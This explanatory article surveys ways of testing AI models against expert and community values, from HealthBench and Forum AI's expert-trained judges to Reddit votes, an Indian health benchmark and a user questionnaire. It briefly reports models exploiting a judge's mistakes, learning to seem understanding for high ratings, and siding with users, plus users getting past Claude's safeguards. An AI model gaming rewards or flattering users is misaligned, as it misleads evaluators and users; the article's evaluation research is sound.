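HealthBench scores rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3, a 2025 model, according to OpenAI. On a version limited to criteria that at least two physicians had validated, the same models scored 88.7% and 92.8%. The models therefore differed far less on criteria that physicians agreed on than on the full set, where one physician's preferences may count for more.

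According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could still improve the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them. By April 2025, unedited answers from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored those written by physicians. This doesn't make the models better doctors, because a physician who sends a patient three well-chosen sentences can miss many criteria that a long answer would meet.

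A successor, *HealthBench Professional*, tests how well models respond to clinicians' requests, such as for help with a patient's care, documentation or medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations, and three or more physicians wrote and finalised each rubric. According to LLM Reference, the standard score adjusts for response length, which should reduce the benefit of padding.

In April 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 on OpenAI's test when running in ChatGPT for Clinicians, the company's product for medical work, and 48.1 without it. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and physicians 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* raises the question of how much of the 11-point gain comes from the product and how much from the way OpenAI built the test. The test conversations were written in that product, but OpenAI also picked examples that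 were difficult for its own models, which could put those models at a disadvantage against other companies'.

### Forum AI's method

A judge can learn from practitioners' verdicts as well as their written criteria. In October 2026, Goldfarb and colleagues described how Forum AI, a company that builds such evaluations, does this. They all work there, so they have an interest in the method's success.

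The process starts with interviews. Forum AI looks for people whose conclusions others regularly challenge, such as analysts and investigators, and tests candidates on settled and ambiguous cases. For political topics, it chooses people with a range of views. Interviewers show AI-written answers to the people selected and ask them about cues, comparisons and hypotheticals, as in cognitive task analysis. The company has done several hundred hours of these interviews across fields.

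A small group of Forum AI's own experts then turns the transcripts into standards. Each standard has categories or a scale, and space for raters to explain their choice. The group revises the standards until outside experts can apply them consistently.

Next, a mostly different group of experts labels a set of responses. A senior expert settles disagreements, and if the same disagreement keeps coming up, the company revises the standard. When experts simply hold different views, a larger group decides, by majority vote if necessary.

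Finally, engineers adjust a judge until it reproduces these labels. The standards must stay fixed at this stage, because engineers could otherwise improve agreement by redefining the task to suit the judge. They leave simple steps, such as adding up scores, to ordinary code.

Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about the news. For source quality, the judge sorts every cited source into one of six types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, and flags outlets whose content a state controls. It flags Russia's RT but not the BBC, which is publicly funded but editorially independent. For neutrality, the judge first identifies the kind of request. If a user asks for an argument for one side, the judge counts writing it as neutral and refusing as not neutral. If a question contains a false premise, the answer should correct it without overdoing it.

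The researchers measured agreement between two experts with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Goldfarb and colleagues aimed for at least 0.67 between experts, and for an F1 above 0.70 between the judge and the experts' final labels. These are the results on responses that they had not used to adjust the judge:

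| Standard | Two experts (α) | Judge and experts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns use different scales, so the 0.97 doesn't mean that the judge was more reliable than the experts. When a label is rare, even a few disagreements can lower alpha a lot. Suppose 5% of sources are state-controlled. Two experts labelling at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of sources. If the experts actually disagree on 3%, which is only four or five sources in a test of about 150, alpha is 1 − 3/9.5 = 0.68.

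These experts agreed with each other much more than the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot responses, probably in part because they answered narrower questions, such as whether a source is a newspaper or a think tank. But their agreement shows only that two people can apply the standards, and two other panels might have written different standards. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also acknowledge that settling on a single label for each case hides real ambiguity.

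### Does the judge need the experts?

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, to build a source-quality judge without expert guidance. The agents saw sample answers and citations but no expert labels, and had one chance to revise their work.

| Agreement with experts | Judge with expert guidance | Claude Code alone | Codex alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
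| Spotting problematic sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Ranking of whole responses (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

They conclude that a capable model can't work out experts' standards for itself. The comparison doesn't clearly show this, because the agents didn't have the experts' definition of "problematic". An agent that treated a company's website as a good source for the company's own prices would lose marks for using a different definition. Giving an agent the finished standards but no labels would show how much the labels add. That would be useful to the encyclopedia's editors, who have twelve written rules but no labelled answers.

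Even with expert guidance, the judge's scores for whole responses correlated only weakly with the experts' scores (0.37). A developer choosing between two models would care most about this figure. Forum AI also keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, which is sensible but makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

### Can a model tell what a community values?

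In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can recognise what a community values without a written standard. They took 75,000 comments posted in 15 Reddit communities in 2016 and 2017, on subjects from video games to legal advice. Half were "high" comments, with scores (upvotes minus downvotes) in the top 5% for their community. The rest came from the bottom 70%.

The researchers report a measure called AUROC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random high comment above a random low one. Guessing gives 0.50. They tried several kinds of prompt:

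| Prompt | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Three labelled examples | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| A psychological framework of basic values | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Description of the community | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Description and the comment being answered | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

Small models did better after training on labelled comments. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 0.65 when given only the comment, and 0.71 when also given the description and the comment it replied to. Text classifiers trained separately for each community scored highest, at 0.74.

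When asked the plain question, the models rejected over 80% of the high comments. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often marked down comments for being short or containing swear words, and missed in-jokes. In expert communities, it sometimes accepted comments that merely sounded authoritative.

The researchers' wording probably lowered the prompted models' scores. They asked whether each comment was in the top 5%, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that took the 5% literally would answer no almost every time. The models also gave only yes-or-no answers, which reduces AUROC to the average of the share of high comments accepted and the share of low comments rejected. A model that accepts 15% of the high comments and rejects 97% of the low ones scores (0.15 + 0.97) / 2 = 0.56, however well it could have ranked them. The classifiers gave probabilities,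 so they didn't have this problem. All three prompted models are also much less capable than current ones.

A single classifier trained on all 15 communities reached 0.73, almost the same as separate classifiers for each community. This weakens Goyal and colleagues' conclusion that platforms need separate models for separate communities. Their stronger finding is that approval differs from good manners, since ranking comments by how inoffensive they were did worse than guessing (0.45).

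### Do upvotes measure values?

Upvotes record what people chose when nobody was asking about their values, so they avoid the problem of editors who recite the style guide. But early comments get more readers, and people tend to vote for what is already popular. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge these effects but did not try to separate them from the effect of a comment's content.

Voters may not be practitioners, either. Anyone can upvote a confident answer in a legal advice forum, and a lawyer who knows it is wrong has only one vote. Voters could miss wrong legal advice, just as Chi and colleagues' lay raters often missed a model siding with the user. Experienced members of each community could label a few hundred comments without seeing the scores. Comparing their labels with the scores would show how far votes and expert judgement agree there.

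What people enjoy from each other may also differ from what they want from a chatbot. A joke from a fellow player can be the best comment in a thread and still be annoying when a chatbot gives it as an answer to a question about the game.

### Health questions from Indian communities

Physicians supplied the criteria for *HealthBench*. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, researchers in India instead consulted the people who might use a health chatbot. Five civil-society organisations first described what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. Fifteen paid workers then drew on their own lives to write 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. One question is whether papaya leaves help against dengue, as some people say. Another is from someone with diabetes who doesn't feel like taking medication.

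23 native speakers rated responses from three models for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, and chose between paired responses. The researchers wrote no reference answers, because many of the questions have no single right answer and because they didn't want to reintroduce institutional biases.

Two AI judges, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, did the same. Their ratings were almost all near the top of the scale, while people's varied much more. The judges' ratings correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's. Agreement between two judges is therefore weak evidence that either agrees with the community. The 0.13 figure is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people's ratings would match, and ratings bunched near the top leave little variation to correlate.

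The native speakers could judge whether an answer was clear and usable in their circumstances, but they were not medical experts and rated accuracy by whether the information seemed trustworthy. They could have rated a fluent answer recommending papaya leaves highly, so clinicians need to check a health chatbot's answers separately.

### Asking users whether a system shares their values

Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, developed a questionnaire for users. They collected 1,429 questionnaire items from earlier research and removed duplicates and irrelevant ones. Seven experts rated the remaining 274 for relevance, and about 600 people then tried out the best 106. The final version has 13 statements, which users rate from 1 to 5. They fall into two groups:

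- **Value understanding** has eight statements, such as that the system "knows why I prefer a certain action".
- **Value manifestation** has five, all worded negatively and scored in reverse, such as that the system "led me away from what I wanted".

To see whether the scale detects real differences, the researchers showed people good and bad versions of the same system. The good travel assistant planned a cheap trip to London, England, while the bad one ignored the budget and planned a trip to London, Ontario. The good version scored 0.96 standard deviations higher on manifestation and 0.45 higher on understanding. The differences between a careful and a risky self-driving car were 0.81 and 0.24.

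A system can score high on one part of the scale and low on the other, so Hegemann and colleagues recommend reporting both. For example, a user may feel well understood by a therapy chatbot and still reject its advice. The scale has not yet been tested outside Britain and the United States, and the participants watched videos or read conversations instead of using the systems themselves.

A high score also isn't always what a practitioner would want. A pupil who asks for the answer and gets a guiding question may well agree that the tutor "led me away from what I wanted", and the tutor would then lose marks for something good teachers do on purpose.

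Hegemann and colleagues suggest that developers could use the scale as a reward, either by training a reward model on users' responses or by having a judge fill in the questionnaire for them. They warn that a model might then learn to appear understanding without being so. For example, a few sympathetic phrases might be enough to earn a high rating on the statement that the system "can put itself in my shoes". They recommend pairing the scale with measures that don't depend on the user's impression.

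### Reading values off real conversations

Tests use questions that somebody chose, whereas *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, April 2025) looked at what Claude did in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's responses depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the conversations and named the values each response expressed.

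This produced a list of 3,307 values, which Zhang and colleagues later used to look for conflicts in developers' standards. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%). Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries", which came up unusually often in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy", which did so in discussions of controversial events. Claude strongly resisted a user's values in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when people wanted something harmful or unethical.

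The method can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. Rare values such as "dominance" pointed the researchers to conversations where users may have got around Claude's safeguards. Similarly, if "enthusiasm" kept turning up in the chatbot's answers, the encyclopedia's editors would have reason to check whether its tone was really neutral.

The labels are too broad to show whether Claude meets a profession's standards, though. The three psychiatrists who disagreed about good care would presumably all endorse "professionalism". Human reviewers found that the extracted values fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but labels this general are easy to fit to a conversation. The researchers also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to see helpfulness in its own behaviour because its training emphasised it. The method needs real users, so it can only find problems after release.

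### When similar models train and grade

If the judge that supplied the reward also grades the final test, any of the judge's mistakes that the model has learned to exploit will raise the model's test score too. Using Claude to assess Claude is one case of this problem.

Some circular tests are harder to recognise. *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models plan language lessons. AI models draft the tasks, criteria and reference answers, and language-teaching experts revise them. A version of Claude is then given a reference answer and grades the responses. The experts' review should catch many errors, but a response that resembles what an AI would write may still have an advantage.

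A judge from another company helps if it makes different mistakes. In the Indian study, judges from two developers agreed with each other more than with people, which is a reason to doubt that their mistakes differ. The study also shows that a judge doesn't always favour its own answers. Sarvam-M, one of the three models tested, preferred Qwen3's answers when used as a judge, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

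A different judge cannot fill gaps in the standard either. Even a perfect judge would have missed whatever OpenAI's guides to mental health conversations left out.

### What a held-out panel adds

A held-out panel consists of practitioners who neither wrote the standard nor supplied the labels used to adjust the automatic judge. *RubricsTree* (2026) used six such experts to check a judge for health assistants. The judge agreed with the experts much more closely when it worked from small yes-or-no criteria than when it worked from general principles (an intraclass correlation of 0.88 versus 0.29).

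That is a check on the judge. To check the standard, the panel has to assess the answers before seeing the rules, or its members will look for violations instead of using their own judgement. Suppose editors from another encyclopedia read 100 of the chatbot's answers and decide which they would publish. Someone else checks the same answers against the twelve rules, with these invented results:

| | Panel would publish | Panel would not publish |
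|---|---|---|
| Obeys every rule | 60 | 20 |
| Breaks a rule | 15 | 5 |

The panel would publish three-quarters of the answers that obey the rules and three-quarters of those that don't, so obeying the rules makes no difference to whether an answer is good enough. An ordinary test would miss this because it would report only that 80% of the answers obey the standard. The 20 answers that obey the rules but that the panel would not publish probably point to missing rules, and the 15 that break the rules but that the panel would publish probably point to rules that are too broad.

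The panel has to consist of practitioners. In a pilot of their language-teaching test, Edgell and colleagues asked 39 postgraduate students whether the criteria for each task could tell good responses from poor ones. The average rating was 3.93 out of 5, but alpha was −0.01, so the students agreed with each other no more than they would by chance. Only eight had any teaching experience. Inexperience may explain the disagreement, or experienced teachers may disagree about the criteria too.

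Edgell and colleagues plan to repeat the exercise with practitioners, who will also compare AI answers with the model answers without knowing which is which. The researchers will later label one answer in each pair as the AI's, sometimes falsely. This should show whether teachers mark an answer down because they think a machine wrote it. The study needs about 2,400 hours of practitioners' time for 1,300 tasks, so a small profession would have to use far fewer tasks.

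Colleagues from the same office may share the original editors' blind spots, which is a reason to recruit the panel from other institutions. Even then, the panel can't represent readers. The encyclopedia would have to ask readers separately, including the young people whom neither workshop involved, and could also test whether they understood what they had read. Once the editors have revised their rules to fit the panel's verdicts, those verdicts are no longer held out, so testing the next version requires new answers, preferably from new people.
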